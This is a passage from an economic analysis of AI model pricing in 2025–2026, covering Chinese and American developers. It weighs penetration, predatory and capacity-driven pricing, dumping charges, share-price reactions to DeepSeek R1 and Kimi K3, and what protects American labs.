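| Buyers of the strong model | 56 | 61 |
| Buyers of the weak model | 24 | 28 |
| Strong developer's profit | $1,568 | $750 |
| Weak developer's profit | $144 | $127 |

The strong developer loses half its profit even though its rival's costs have not changed. The weak developer also earns slightly less, because the two now compete harder for the same buyers.

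American prices in the summer of 2026 followed this pattern. OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model, which had close Chinese rivals, by 80%, but charged more for its new flagship than for the old one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also fits the pattern, since it came close to the American flagships in ability and cost far more than other Chinese models.

An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to handle 95% of businesses' queries, leaving 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. If each of those harder queries cost 20 times as much as the others, the American companies would still earn about half of the revenue.

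Quality can't explain the price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, however. At the start of August, it scored one point below Luna on the Intelligence Index and cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI's price cut (Shao and Graylin, *Has the AI race shifted*, 2026). Models this similar should sell for similar prices unless one developer has lower costs or another reason to charge less. Later that month, the price of V4 Flash rose almost fourfold. If its cost per task rose in proportion, it became more expensive to use than Luna.

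### Penetration pricing

Jiang reported that analysts described the discounts in China in June as a land grab for market share. Such a strategy pays only if customers stay when prices rise.

Zhang and colleagues found two heavily used models whose developers raised a promotional launch price after customers had adopted them: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in July 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, in August 2026. The practice is therefore not limited to Chinese developers. It is also uncommon, as list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks that paid models were on sale.

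DeepSeek's customers did not have to pay the higher price for long, because the cheaper V4.1 Flash arrived in September. The rapid turnover on OpenRouter also makes penetration pricing risky. A leading model typically loses half its revenue share within 12 weeks, mostly to rivals, so a developer can't count on selling its next model to the customers it won with a discount. Taboga mentions that Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Such a customer could probably leave DeepSeek too.

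The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) argue that Chinese developers have already begun to profit from the users they attracted, citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Penetration pricing predicts this, but a new licence does not cancel the rights that came with an older model. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the companies the committees investigated, had not paid any Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). To charge them, a developer would have to offer a new model good enough that they would accept its terms.

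Office software fits the theory better, because a business that has built its routines around an assistant can't replace it by editing a line of code. Tencent more than doubled the price of the top company subscription for its assistants.

### The two tests for predatory pricing

In predatory pricing, a company deliberately loses money until its rivals leave, then raises its price. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the US Supreme Court required proof that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost and that the seller had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses later. European Union law also compares price with cost but does not require proof of recoupment.

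American courts often use average variable cost, which covers only costs that rise with output. For a model, that includes inference but not research or training. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* makes the same distinction, explaining that free weights save a company the cost of research but not of running the model.

By that measure, and under the narrow reading of China's Price Law, DeepSeek's API prices were above cost on average and Zhipu's were borderline in early 2025. Giving away weights is harder to classify, because the price is zero but each extra download also costs the developer almost nothing.

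Recouping the losses is the bigger obstacle. Suppose a developer spends $3 to serve a million tokens, charges $1 and sells 500 trillion tokens in a year, losing $1 billion. If its rivals then leave and it raises the price to $7, it makes a $2 billion annual profit on the same volume and recovers the loss in six months.

Now suppose the developer has published the model's weights and another company can serve the model for $3.20. Customers will switch to that host if the developer charges much more. At $3.20 the developer earns only $100 million a year and needs ten years to recover its loss, by which time hardly anyone will want the model.

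A developer could get around this by keeping its next model closed or by charging hosts for a licence. Hosts might also lack the chips to take on more customers. But the old weights remain available and limit what the developer can charge for a slightly better successor. This limit weakens as the gap between the old model and newer ones grows.

Predatory pricing also requires that few competitors survive, and the market has become less concentrated. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Du calls the 2026 level moderate, but under the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines anything above 1,800 is high.

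Even if DeepSeek drove out OpenAI and Anthropic, it would still face Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept selling in 2026, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. Predation is therefore the least convincing explanation for any one Chinese developer's prices.

### Cheap models that sell something else

A company with a cloud business can lose money on a model and earn it back when customers rent computing. This probably does not explain low Chinese token prices, because the lowest prices in 2026 came mainly from DeepSeek, which has no large cloud business. Alibaba has one, but the cheapest outside host of its open models typically charged 83% less than Alibaba did.

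Alibaba gives away weights and chatbot use, then charges full price for running models. The explanation therefore fits free downloads and free apps better than API prices. Even the free weights may not last, because giving them away doesn't cover the cost of training. Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that a shift in Alibaba's approach was worrying developers who depend on Qwen.

### Scarce capacity

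A developer with idle chips gains from any sale priced above its running cost. Once the chips are full, it earns more by raising the price until demand matches what it can supply. If customers want 50% more tokens than the developer can supply, it would have to raise its price by 24% to 80%, based on the range of price coefficients that Zhang and colleagues estimated for OpenRouter.

DeepSeek's August increase was much larger. By the same estimates, an almost fourfold increase would eventually cut demand for V4 Flash by about 60% or more. Either the shortage was severe or DeepSeek also wanted higher profits.

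DeepSeek seems to have raised prices partly for profit. It more than doubled V4 Flash's output price even during off-peak hours, when its chips should have been less busy, although foreign customers may have kept them occupied. The company was raising money and preparing to go public. Rai noted that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would for the first time have to weigh investors' expectations against rapid expansion and the cost of infrastructure.

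Still, scarcity explains the timing of DeepSeek's price changes better than the other accounts do. Prices rose after months of outages and fell once DeepSeek had a model that was cheaper to run and let the same chips serve more people. If DeepSeek had been using penetration or predatory pricing, it would have had no reason to lower its prices so soon after raising them, unless rivals such as Luna forced it to.

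### The charge of dumping

In trade law, dumping means exporting a product for less than its price at home or less than its full cost. A government that wants to impose duties must show harm to its own industry, but need not show that the exporter will recoup its losses. These rules were written for goods and fit online services and downloaded files poorly.

DeepSeek's prices would pass the version of this test that compares prices at home and abroad. In July it charged 6 yuan for V4 Pro's output in China and $0.87 abroad, which is nearly the same amount. Its prices would fail the version that compares them with full costs, because DeepSeek made an overall loss and so its revenue did not cover research and other fixed costs.

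The charge is strongest if the Chinese state is the party that expects to benefit. A state doesn't need to recover its money through higher prices if it values dependence on Chinese technology or damage to American companies. The House committees say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. They also quote researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They cite Huawei as a precedent. Its affordable network equipment spread through rural America despite a warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

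In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, Peter Burns argues that the effect of a collapse in margins depends on when it happens. American developers and their suppliers have financed enormous investments on the expectation of high margins. A collapse in 2032, after the companies had earned their money back, would be an ordinary stage in a maturing industry, but a collapse now could stop the investment. Burns also argues that the damage from free models would be permanent, because nobody can withdraw them.

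Economic theory gives some support to this worry. Zhang and colleagues' model implies that developers already invest too little from society's point of view, because customers keep much of the benefit of a better AI model. Free imitations could further reduce the incentive to invest. If Chinese developers also saved on research by training on American models' outputs, as US agencies allege, then American companies paid for part of the research behind their competitors' models.

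The main reply is that, as Shao and Graylin point out, overseas cloud companies do much of the work of running the models, and customers pay them for it. A host in the United States pays American rents and gets no Chinese electricity discount. If it can sell a Chinese model cheaply and still make a profit, the model really is cheap to run.

The known subsidies are also too small to explain the prices. Burns cites power discounts of up to half, but these save only about 3% of the cost of running a chip. Taboga warns against attributing any particular price to subsidies alone, because the available information does not separate the effects of public support from those of engineering and commercial strategy.

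Shao and Graylin go too far when they say that American chip controls, rather than a grand strategy, forced companies into the open releases. China's State Council has explicitly called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists weakening opponents' business models among the possible motives and disputes that a shortage of computing power explains the policy. A government can encourage a practice that companies also find useful, so evidence of one motive doesn't rule out the other.

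The harm Burns predicts had also not occurred by the autumn. Anthropic's gross margin was still high, and price cuts had cost the company little. The security risks the committees describe may still justify restrictions, but those risks would exist even if Chinese models were expensive.

### How investors reacted to R1 and Kimi K3

Investors have money at stake in whether low prices last, so share prices are another kind of evidence. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared market movements around the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each figure is the change in closing price from the first to the last day of the period.

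| Share or index | After R1, 24–27 January 2025 | After K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell the most. Taboga interprets R1 as news about costs. If a strong model needed so little computing, the world might need fewer chips, which was bad for Nvidia.

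Moonshot charged close to frontier prices for K3, so its release brought no such news. Taboga reads the release as news that another company could supply a strong model. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open one that accepted images and video. K3 threatened both positions. Its output tokens cost more than three times as much as GLM-5.2's, so investors probably feared competition on quality rather than on price.

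The share prices of Alibaba and Tencent, which have other businesses that can profit from a good model, barely moved. Futures linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0%, but these trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may not reflect most investors' views well.

None of these figures isolates the effect of a release. Both periods fell during earnings season, and the July period also coincided with a wider revaluation of semiconductor companies and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news could have deepened the falls or offset part of them, so Taboga does not treat the figures even as upper limits. The figures also depend on the dates chosen, since the reaction to R1 came several days after its release.

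General market news probably does not explain all of Zhipu's loss. A share that normally moved three times as much as the Nasdaq 100 would have fallen by about 9%, but Zhipu fell 35%. Zhipu and MiniMax only went public in 2026, however, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have lowered their share prices as much.

The fear that followed R1 proved wrong, at least over the next 18 months. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even though these models' share of tokens fell from 64% to 23%.

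Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion after K3's release, when its revenue was running at $300 million a year. Investors who pay 100 times revenue expect a company to grow enormously. They may tolerate low prices while use is rising, but they will eventually want profits.

### What protects American companies

Customers usually buy a service that includes more than the model. Taboga argues that American companies can keep charging more because publishing a model's weights doesn't provide the rest of the service: the software around the model, access to users, computing capacity and a contract with someone who accepts responsibility.

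Switching also takes work, because a company that uses Claude Code or Codex has to set up permissions, connect the agent to its own systems and test the results. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens against $0.23 for open models. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Customers were evidently paying for something besides test scores, or the 10% difference in performance mattered a great deal to them.

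That protection weakened quickly on OpenRouter, as the 23% share in July 2026 shows. The two studies define their shares differently, but the fall is too large to come from definitions alone.

The company that makes a model doesn't always control its distribution. The coding tool Cursor has reportedly used versions of Kimi without most users noticing, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. Users may find it hard to leave Cursor, but Cursor can replace the model it uses. In that case, switching costs protect the app and put more pressure on the model's developer.

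Companies can address some concerns about trusting Chinese models by running them on American computers. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American providers' computers, where an assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. This keeps the data out of China but does not remove worries about how the models behave. Some governments have imposed stricter limits. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. In the United States, a bill to keep such models out of federal agencies had not become law by August 2026.

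American companies also learn from their customers' conversations and corrections. A rival can copy some of what they learn through distillation, but Taboga explains why this works less well for long tasks. If an imitating model has a chance ε of straying from the original model's path at each step, its chance of straying at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With a 1% chance per step, that is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. A model that has only copied correct answers may be unable to recover after straying. American companies' protection from imitation would shrink if Chinese developers did more of their own training through trial and error, as DeepSeek did with R1.

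Rapid improvement also helps American laboratories. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 to top the Intelligence Index. But The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes how American laboratories have to move fast to stay only slightly ahead, which means spending heavily on each new model.

Serving capacity may have been the most effective protection in 2026. Moonshot had a model that customers wanted but had to turn new subscribers away. Published weights let other hosts meet some of that demand, but those hosts also need chips. Taboga warns that this advantage could shrink if Chinese companies learned to make competitive chips in large numbers. More chips would also ease the shortage that gave DeepSeek a reason to raise its prices in August.
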